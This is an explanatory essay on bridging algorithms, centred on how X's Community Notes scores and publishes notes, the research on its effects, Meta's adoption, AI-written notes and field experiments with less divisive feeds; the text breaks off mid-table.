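*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) calls a system bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A platform can't easily measure that effect for each post, so it needs a signal that tends to accompany it. The published version of the paper calls the signal behind Community Notes "diverse approval". A post can have diverse approval without having the effect. People on every side approve of puppy videos, for example, but the videos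 probably do nothing for political understanding.

### What bridging is not

Bridging requires support from both camps, even when one is much larger, whereas under majority rule a large enough camp can win without any support from the other.

Popularity measures how many people approve of something, regardless of who they are. A post's million likes may all come from one party's supporters.

Bridging doesn't require moderate content either. People at opposite political extremes can agree on facts that aren't centrist positions, such as that a video of a bombing is two years old. Ovadya and Thorburn say explicitly that they don't want to bring everyone to a homogeneous centre or eliminate conflict.

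Bridging differs from exposure diversity in that it concerns what people approve of rather than what they see. A platform could achieve exposure diversity by showing everyone an equal mix of insults from both sides. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that exposure to the other side is a valid sign of bridging, because some research suggests that indiscriminately showing people the other side's posts can make relations worse.

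### The case for bridging

The people who built Community Notes did not want anyone at the company to decide what was true. In *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, recalls that many people did not want a technology or media company to judge what was misleading. A label that readers think is biased is unlikely to inform them, even when it is correct. The team therefore built no button for promoting or demoting a particular note. X can remove a note that breaks its rules, but its only other options when it dislikes a result are to change the system or turn it off. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results.

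Bridging also prevents one faction from deciding alone. When the pilot began in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Under that rule, 42 raters from one camp could publish a note over the objections of 8 from the other, and a camp short of votes could recruit more raters. With bridging, extra votes from the same camp help very little. A faction could try to pass some of its members off as opponents, but they would first have to build a history of rating like the other side.

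Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, makes the stronger claim that people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. This is plausible for doctored photographs and misquoted statistics, where both sides can check the source, but less so where both sides share an error. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that some people on the left and some on the right may hold the same prejudice against a minority, and a claim that appeals to that prejudice could win support from both.

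The opposite problem arises when a note is correct but one camp won't accept it. Coleman says there may be little point in showing such a note, because it might not inform anyone and could reduce trust in the system. That may be true of committed partisans, but a reader with no settled view might have learned something. Under this standard, even an accurate note has to be useful to people on both sides, so one side can keep it off a post by consistently declining to rate it helpful.

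Some critics object to the goal of bridging itself, arguing that some groups are too abhorrent to bridge to, or that even destructive conflict can drive social change. Someone who shared Ruth's view that anger at injustice is a duty might ask why a post about evictions should need approval from people who sympathise with landlords. Bridging's intended effects can also conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of political violence. Whether that counts as progress is a moral question that can't be settled by measurement.

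### How the algorithm predicts a rating

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced the 84% rule. They worked at Twitter, and they developed it from 45 weeks of pilot data, in which 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes. The algorithm is a form of matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems commonly use to predict what people will like. It takes a table of who rated which note and how, most of it empty, and looks for a small set of numbers that reproduces the ratings. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The prediction for any rater and note is:

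predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's intercept + (rater's position × note's position)

- The **global average** reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The **rater's leniency** is how much more readily this rater does so than others.
- The **note's intercept** is how helpful people find the note beyond what the other terms explain.
- The **positions** place raters and notes on a single axis, with zero in the middle. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and raises the prediction. When they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.

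Suppose the global average is 0.4, a rater's leniency is 0.1 and a note's intercept is 0.1. If the rater's position is 0.8 and the note's is 0.5, the product of their positions is 0.4 and the predicted rating is 1. For an equally lenient rater at −0.8, the product is −0.4 and the predicted rating is 0.2. The model predicts that the first rater will like the note and the second will reject it, and the difference is due entirely to the raters' positions.

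The system learns these numbers without being told who is on the left or the right. It starts from rough guesses and adjusts them repeatedly until its predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible. Raters end up near or far from each other depending on how similarly they judge the same notes. Which camp gets the positive numbers is arbitrary. The axis mostly tracks left and right, although *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) finds a further divide, apparently over trust in institutions, that a single axis cannot represent.

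Community Notes uses the product of the positions to discount agreement that the raters' views would explain, whereas an ordinary recommender system would use it to give each person items close to their own views. The note's intercept represents the agreement that remains. The intercept is the same for every reader, so the decision to publish is too.

### A worked example

Suppose all raters are at either +1 or −1, and the global average and everyone's leniency are zero. For raters at +1, the predicted rating is then the note's intercept plus its position, and for raters at −1, it is the intercept minus the position. The following notes are invented.

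| | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Overall approval | Intercept | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | **80%** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | **0.75** | 0 |

Everyone at +1 approved of note A, so its intercept plus its position must equal 1. Nobody at −1 approved of it, so its intercept minus its position must equal 0. The intercept and position are therefore both 0.5. For note B, the sum and the difference must both equal 0.75, so the intercept is 0.75 and the position is 0. Note B has the higher intercept, although a smaller share of its raters approved of it.

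In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, and each camp counts equally whatever its size. If 800 people at +1 approved of note A instead of 8, its overall approval would rise to almost 100%, but its intercept would still be 0.5. The intercept would rise only if more people at −1 approved of the note.

The example shows how the algorithm ranks notes, not whether X would publish them. Note A's intercept of 0.5 is above X's threshold of 0.40, but the note wouldn't necessarily pass in the real system. There, raters occupy many points on the axis, the global average and raters' leniency account for part of the approval, and the algorithm penalises large fitted values (regularisation).

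### When only one camp has rated a note

Regularisation matters most when one camp hasn't rated a note. Suppose eight people at +1 approve of note C and nobody at −1 has seen it. Any intercept and position that add up to 1 fit these ratings equally well, so the note could be excellent, with an intercept of 1 and a position of 0, or purely partisan, with an intercept of 0 and a position of 1.

The algorithm chooses between them by adding a penalty to its prediction error. In the 2022 version, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each position, so explaining approval by position adds a smaller penalty. Under the example's other assumptions, note C gets an intercept of about 0.17 and a position of about 0.83. If both multipliers were 0.15, each value would be about 0.5.

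Under X's settings, Community Notes attributes praise from one camp mainly to partisanship until the other camp has also rated the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose these settings because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. That priority is reasonable for a company worried about its reputation, but someone more worried about uncorrected falsehoods might choose differently.

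### From the intercept to publication

In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the algorithm reaches a decision as follows:

1. It leaves out notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10.
2. It fits the model and gives each remaining note a provisional label. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 is "helpful", and one with an intercept of −0.08 or below is "not helpful". Anything in between "needs more ratings".
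3. It checks the raters against these labels. They stay in only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the label that the note went on to receive. Raters who also write notes must have written at least five times as many helpful notes as unhelpful ones, and their notes must have an average intercept of at least 0.05.
4. It fits the model again without the ratings of those who failed, and applies the same thresholds.

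The current system also requires a note's position to be between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. This excludes a strongly one-sided note even if its intercept is high enough. X has also added other models and checks, including separate models for particular topics, but the intercept still largely determines which notes are published. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on a large set of public ratings, a randomly chosen published note had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3% of the time. A note's position alone predicted publication no better than guessing.

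In the pilot, the check on raters removed about half of the raters and about half of the ratings. It keeps out people who rate carelessly or maliciously, but it can also exclude people who often dissent for good reasons. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) observes that the model gives all the remaining raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, so a rater who follows every link counts no more than one who doesn't.

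Raters and X's staff share authority over Community Notes. Raters judge each note without an editor's approval, but staff decided how to turn the ratings into a result, including how much agreement is enough, whose ratings count and how to treat missing ones. Outsiders can see these decisions in the published code but have no say in them.

Polis, a public consultation tool that Taiwan has used to shape digital policy, defines opposing groups differently. It asks people to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, sorts them into two to five groups by their votes, and highlights the statements that have support across the groups. Community Notes places each rater somewhere along an axis instead of dividing raters into groups. Meta has a similar system for its own apps, also called *Community Notes*, which looks for agreement among contributors whose past ratings show that they normally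 disagree.

### Whether bridging selects better notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm with surveys of Twitter users who were not in the pilot. They showed everyone a potentially misleading tweet, and some people also saw a note with it. They then asked whether people agreed with the tweet's main claim. A separate group rated how helpful the notes were.

A December 2021 survey of 7,387 respondents compared several ways of selecting notes. People who saw a note that had passed the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. The average reduction for all the notes in the survey was also 22%, so the 84% rule added nothing. The reduction was 41% for notes selected by matrix factorisation. Democrats found these notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than those from the simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points more. This suggests that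 the older methods had been selecting notes that appealed more to the left.

However, the comparison covered only 38 notes, and the researchers used this survey to choose their algorithm. The best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. In April 2022 they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes with 15,935 respondents and found a 26% reduction. That is probably a fairer estimate of its effect, although the later survey also included notes that scored too low for publication. It did not include the 84% rule, so it can't show how much of the advantage over majority voting remained.

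The result also depends on what people are asked. The notes made no significant difference when the researchers asked people whether the tweet was accurate, rather than whether they agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a correction but still call a tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth.

These surveys concern notes on particular posts. Ranking a whole feed by bridging can push controversial subjects down the list, as Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*.

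### What changed after the switch from majority rule

Twitter replaced the 84% rule on 28 February 2022 and told contributors in a banner on the rating page. Contributors now had less reason to praise a weak note from their own side, since that praise alone could no longer get it published. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) examined whether contributors' behavior changed. They fitted the same model to the eight months before the switch and the seven months after it, and compared the two periods.

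Before the switch, contributors' positions on the axis formed two distinct peaks, one for each camp. Afterwards the peaks gradually became less pronounced. The positions of notes changed in the same way.

Bertani and colleagues also looked at who rated whom. They drew a positive link from one contributor to another if the first mostly rated the second's notes as helpful, and a negative link if the first mostly rated them as unhelpful. They then divided the contributors into two camps with as few misfits as possible, where a misfit is a negative link within a camp or a positive link between camps. They measured alignment as the proportional reduction in misfits compared with a network in which the same positive and negative links are shuffled at random. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, equivalent to an increase from 260 to 351 misfits for every 1,000 that random shuffling would leave.

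The share of negative links between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but these links followed the divide between camps less closely. This may be because contributors became more willing to reject poor notes from their own side. Bertani and colleagues suggest another explanation. Newcomers must earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual outcome, and spotting an obvious flaw takes less effort than confirming that a note's sources support it.

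Newcomers are unlikely to explain the change, although the number of people rating notes roughly doubled between the two periods. When Bertani and colleagues kept only contributors who had been active before the switch, alignment fell even further, to 0.620, and the share of negative links rose to 45%. This doesn't prove that the algorithm was responsible. There was no comparison group that kept the old rule, and Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which presumably changed what people were arguing about. A dispute that divides people differently from domestic politics could also have made the camps less distinct.

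The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weaker. Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outsiders judge each one. Each note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who found it unhelpful. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, meaning the share of "helpful" judgments rose from about 58% to 64%. A difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.155). They also sampled notes regardless of whether the algorithm had labelled them helpful, so the test measures the quality of what contributors wrote, not how well bridging chose among their notes.

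## What Community Notes achieves and what it leaves out

The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate on at least one contentious subject. Allen and colleagues (2024) found that 97% of the notes they checked about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team. The paper also cites an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people trusted fact-checking notes tailored to a post more than generic misinformation flags. But accuracy is fairly easy to achieve on vaccines, because note writers can cite a large scientific literature. Notes on a disputed account of a protest might be less accurate.

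### How much a note slows a false post

Posts that receive notes differ from posts that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. Notes eventually appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they combined several posts without a published note into a weighted average that had gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and this average afterwards.

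In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than it would have without the note. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. The average post collected 1,975 reposts with a note and would have collected 2,234 without one. The note prevented almost half of the reposts still to come, but about three-quarters of the 2,234 had already happened when it appeared.

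The effect therefore depends heavily on speed:

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a note quickly may differ from the others in other ways too, so Slaughter and colleagues don't claim that speed alone explains the pattern. Among the posts that waited longest for a note, views and replies grew faster after the note than they otherwise would have, perhaps because it drew attention to an old post.

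Notes also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, by more than the fall in reposts would explain. This suggests that a note deters people further down the chain more than it deters the author's own followers. Slaughter and colleagues found that later reposts fell by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and 41.8% on left-leaning ones, even though Republicans rate notes as helpful less often than Democrats do. But people who stop sharing a claim may still believe it, and may only have become reluctant to endorse it in public.

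Other research has been less favourable. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that engagement with misleading tweets fell after Twitter expanded the feature, but engagement with fact-checked tweets that were not misleading fell in parallel. The notes therefore did not seem to cause the fall, possibly because they arrived too late. That study compared tweets from before and after the expansion, whereas Slaughter and colleagues followed individual posts before and after they received notes. Both results could be right, since a note that halves later sharing makes little difference to the total if most of the sharing has already happened. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews further mixed findings, including that users gain followers and likes after their posts receive a note.

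### Most notes never appear

Only about one note in ten is ever shown to the public. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, put the share at 10.0% of 437,396 notes in data up to July 2024, and Andreou and Sirivianos put it at 10.85% in June 2026. Estimates of the delay before a note appears vary more. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, cites one study that found an average of 26 hours and another that found 65.7.

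A low share of published notes is not a failure in itself, because many proposed notes are poor and some posts attract several. The Board cites a more worrying finding that when someone had proposed an accurate note on a misleading post, users never saw the note in 74% of cases. It also cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread falsehoods during the 2024 riots after the stabbings in Southport, England. The accounts gathered over 430 million views, and one of their 1,060 posts at the height of the riots received a note.

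Nobody knows what share of misleading posts on X gets a note, because that would require a list of all misleading posts. Adding notes to only some of them may also make the rest seem more accurate. Pennycook and colleagues found this effect in 2020 when only some false headlines carried warnings.

Community Notes protects people better against fraud than against political falsehoods, because notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword and found that X had published 27.2% of those about scams and 22.2% of those about cryptocurrency, but only 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. The keywords were in English and matched only a fifth of the notes, so the figures mostly describe English-language debates. One would expect bridging to produce this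 gap, since people on the left and right can both recognise a fake giveaway but may disagree about whether a claim about immigration is misleading.

### A second divide among raters

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the single axis on which Community Notes places raters is enough. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, giving each rater and note a position on two axes instead of one.

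Andreou and Sirivianos judged each model by how well it predicted ratings they had held back, because a model with more numbers to adjust will always fit its own data better. They ran this comparison on a later release of 55.7 million ratings, because X had withdrawn the larger file. With ratings coded from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 without any positions, 0.309 with one axis, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduced it. When they shuffled the ratings at random, a model with two axes predicted no better than a model with none.

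The second axis might have reflected the subject of a note rather than anything about the raters. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. A rater's position on the second axis improved these predictions more than their position on the first. How people judge notes about guns or climate therefore helps predict how they will judge notes about vaccines, in a way that a single axis can't capture.

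The meaning of the axis is less certain. Notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, while notes about immigration, the topic that most divides left from right, lie near its middle. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. But they did not measure trust directly, and part of the axis may reflect raters' region or language. The test with COVID-19 and Ukraine also does not prove that the pattern it detected is this axis.

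Notes that divide raters on the second axis are much less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos selected notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the 20% that least divided left and right, and grouped these by their distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the middle and 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it.

To see what the single axis misses, suppose four equally large groups of raters judge two notes, one citing a health agency on vaccine safety and the other giving vague context for a celebrity rumour.

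| Share who find the note helpful | Left, trusting | Right, trusting | Left, distrustful | Right, distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine note | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Celebrity note | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If left-wing and right-wing raters each approve of two notes at an average rate of 60%, a model that accounts only for the left-right divide will treat the notes as equally helpful and uncontroversial. It can't distinguish a note that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters find excellent and most of the others reject.

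Adding a second axis would reveal the split but wouldn't get the vaccine note published. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier for notes A and B, the note's intercept, which largely decides publication, would still be 0.6. In the real data, too, the notes furthest out have low intercepts whether the model has one axis or two. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore don't claim that X should have published them, and they caution that some may be less helpful on their merits. For example, distrustful raters may have noticed that a source didn't support the note.

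Someone has to decide whether a split over trust in health agencies should count against a note, because the ratings show only who disagrees with whom. If X required support from both people who trust the agencies and people who don't, those who distrust them could block notes that rely on them. If X required agreement only between left and right, people who distrust the agencies would see notes they reject, which the designers of Community Notes wanted to avoid. People who regard this distrust as a political outlook like any other will probably favour the stricter rule, and those who regard it as a mistake about evidence the looser one.

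In a sense, X lets past ratings determine this choice, since the algorithm uses whichever divide best explains them. The choice still isn't neutral. A technical expert told the Oversight Board that in a country split between liberals and conservatives, the algorithm might instead learn a divide over a football star, if that divide best explained contributors' ratings. The result also depends on who rates most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings.

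The choice of which divide to bridge can especially harm minorities, because people on both sides may share a prejudice against them. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that majorities dominate Community Notes in India, where religion, caste, language and ethnicity overlap. The Board found the risk plausible but could not say how common the problem is.

### Votes after publication, and languages with few raters

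A published note can disappear because the algorithm keeps counting new ratings. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, and from posts by influential accounts or left-leaning authors.

Ratings surge as soon as the public can see a note. Chuai and colleagues compared rating trends before and after that moment, and sorted contributors by how often they had agreed with the note's author in the past. Those who usually agreed with the author became more favourable to the note, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Some notes presumably deserved to disappear, since a larger audience can catch mistakes that a small one missed. But Chuai and colleagues also estimated what would have happened without the shift, and concluded that polarised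 rating, especially by opponents, explained a substantial part of the losses. A note can win agreement among the relatively few people who see it early, then lose it once the note starts to affect an argument.

Organised groups can exploit the same openness. Simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025) suggest that a small number of coordinated raters can influence which notes appear. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had detected no such activity in its own system, but the Board was not convinced that Meta's safeguards were adequate against a large campaign.

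This risk matters for small languages, where X might be tempted to publish notes with fewer ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.33 million. X had published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% of notes overall. Greek notes typically had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, they found that the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, so the shortfall came from a lack of raters and not from how the algorithm treated the notes. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment, at 9.29%. They recommend recruiting more raters. Requiring fewer ratings would be riskiest in small, close-knit communities, where a coordinated group is easiest to assemble.

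### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduce Community Notes there. It built the system on X's published code. Contributors can add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checkers could not rate. Meta may show a post to fewer people if fact-checkers rate it false, but a note does not reduce a post's distribution. In September 2025, Meta reported that it had published about 6% of proposed notes. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, according to Miller and colleagues.

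Meta then asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expands the system abroad. The Board answered in March 2026 without judging how well the system works in the United States. It advised Meta to stay out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict and, at first, out of those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also said Meta should wait to enter countries with repressive governments until it can show that contributors will remain anonymous. The Board urged extreme caution where violence occurs along divisions that a single axis can't represent.

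The Board also did not accept that notes can simply replace professional fact-checkers. Fact-checking organisations are among the sources that notes on X cite most often, so a company that stops paying them may also deprive its volunteers of evidence. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says the company is implementing the Board's advice "in part" and will report to the Board on the criteria it uses for expansion.

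### Notes written by AI

Meta requires a person to submit each note, though that person may use AI to write it. X has allowed automated writers since 2025. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that a single system, the Community Writer, which their team built and released as open-source software, produced 52% of published notes between 2 and 29 June.

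The Community Writer works in five steps:

1. It collects posts on which users have requested a note, or under which they have asked X's chatbot Grok whether the claim is true.
2. A model predicts which of these posts could end up with a published note. In the largest pool, it passes 17% and drops the rest.
3. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. X trained one of them on what raters had found helpful in the past.
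4. Further models reject drafts that are unlikely to succeed. One compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages to check, for example, that a source really contains the image in question.
5. After submission, another model follows the ratings as they arrive and withdraws notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The Community Writer made efficient use of ratings in June, when its notes took up 22% of all ratings but received 55% of all views of published notes. It also had the first note on 60% of the posts where someone else proposed one too, which matters a great deal because a note's benefit declines quickly.

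Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of notes published per day rose by 86% between September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. But if the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of them by then, everyone else published no more than about 89 notes for every 100 published before, and other AI writers wrote some of those. People may therefore be publishing somewhat fewer notes than they used to. In June, 42% of posts with a published note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but some may have stopped trying to compete.

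### AI and human notes on the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 to 0.18.

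The advantage varied with raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the centre and on the left scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, while raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI cited Reuters and the BBC far more often than people did, while people more often cited posts on X. Raters were more likely to say that AI notes had good sources and less likely to call them biased. But if trust in institutions divides raters, as Andreou and Sirivianos believe, an AI that relies on established news outlets may appeal mainly to raters who trust institutions. Li and Bakker did not test this.

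The AI's main weakness was in recognising when a post needed no correction. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters marked the note as unnecessary in an average of 37% of their critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Since February 2026, X has also had people and AI write notes together, with Grok drafting "collaborative notes" and revising them in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May. Revision made the notes more helpful, but only 1.8% were published, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. One reason is that collaborative notes attracted few raters, typically five. They may still be useful, because three-quarters of the posts they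 addressed had no other note.

### Whose judgment remains

Human raters make the final decision on a note, because an AI note needs the same agreement between opposed raters as any other. X's team therefore describes human contributors as the "ultimate authority". But AI now makes many of the earlier decisions, including which posts are worth a note, which drafts anyone sees and which notes stay up long enough to collect ratings. In collaborative notes, it also decides which human suggestions to accept. De and colleagues found that Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. That may be sensible for a fact-checking note, but it still means that AI is judging which objections count.

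Training a model on ratings makes it better at predicting what raters will approve of, which can differ from what is true. This does little harm when raters approve of accurate notes, as they seem to for notes on vaccines. But when opposed groups share a mistake, nothing in their ratings would train the model to correct it. The Oversight Board also worries that AI writers trained on similar data could make notes more uniform and crowd out minority views.

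X's incentives may add to the neglect of divisive subjects. X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may submit 500. An AI writer can therefore reach more people by covering fake giveaways than by covering immigration, where raters rarely agree. Miller and colleagues don't report whether AI writers have moved away from political subjects, but the Community Writer uses its first model to skip posts on which a note would probably fail.

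People can still write notes on the posts that AI skips. In June, 30% of posts with a published note had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on subjects that move fast or need a feel for context. If human writers lose interest, more of the notes that raters judge will be on posts that a model expected them to agree about.

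## Field experiments with less divisive feeds

Community Notes can wait until people from both camps have rated a note, but a feed usually has to rank posts that are only minutes old and have often been seen only by the author's followers. People who dislike a post mostly scroll past it, so the platform can't tell whether the other side objected to it or never noticed it. Researchers who want to apply bridging to a whole feed therefore tend to predict approval instead of measuring it. They use language models or classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a quality in a text, such as compassion.

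### What predicted approval leaves out

A model can predict how people will react to a post as soon as it appears, and a faction can't change the prediction by recruiting raters. But if the model wrongly predicts that conservatives will like a post, they can't block it as they can a Community Note. Whoever built or prompted the model has the authority that raters would otherwise have.

A prediction for "the average Republican" also hides disagreement among Republicans, such as over whether to trust health agencies. And a model trained on older text may not reflect changes in opinion that new ratings will show at once.

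Language models recognise partisanship well. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), three commercial models' scores for 250 news segments explained 82–84% of the variation in people's scores. But judging how partisan a segment is differs from predicting whether the other side would find it worth watching, because people may value an honest partisan argument and dismiss a neutral one as dull.

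### Five alternative rankings

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test of such feeds so far, which began as a competition. They invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political groups, selected three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. They recruited 9,386 American adults, who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X were about to show and changed the selection or order. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

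| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied political stereotypes |
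| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of what a person saw |

Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to the bridging that Community Notes uses. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each candidate post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower score decided its priority. A post with scores of 5 and 2 was excluded, and one with 4 and 4 ranked above one with 5 and 3. Stray and colleagues say that nobody systematically validated these scores. The candidate posts came mainly from news outlets with little political slant, civil society organisations and elected officials, so people had done much of the selection before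 the model scored them.

The first two rankings don't predict approval at all. They use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which trained them on people's ratings of nearly 12,000 online comments. Uprank Bridging averages the scores for six good qualities. The other version also subtracts two kinds of bad ones:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulative persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Manipulative persuasion" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose a tenant's furious account of an eviction scores 0.5 for bridging, because it is personal and compassionate, but 0.6 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity. A dry explainer on eviction law scores 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging ranks the tenant's post first, at 0.5 to 0.3. The other version, which also penalises persuasion and toxicity, ranks the explainer first, at 0.3 to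 0.1. Neither calculation includes evidence of what landlords or their sympathisers think of the two posts.

Classifiers can also learn the wrong thing. The researchers dropped one for nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment.

### Less polarization, but a slightly worse experience

Stray and colleagues had announced in advance that they would pool the five rankings and compare them with the control group. Their index of affective polarization combined ratings of each party's voters on a 100-point thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40. This result is less certain than the one for the whole index because it is statistically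 significant only at the 10% level.

Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general. But they rated their experience on the platforms 0.038 standard deviations worse, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

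Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit on these computers, so the changes were roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on both X and Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't assume their current ranking is the best available compromise between business and society.

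However, the three time figures may not describe all five rankings, because they almost exactly match the paper's separate estimate for the two Uprank rankings alone. A simple average of the five individual effects is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X.

### Which rankings worked

The table shows the effect of each ranking compared with the control group. Bold marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

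| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
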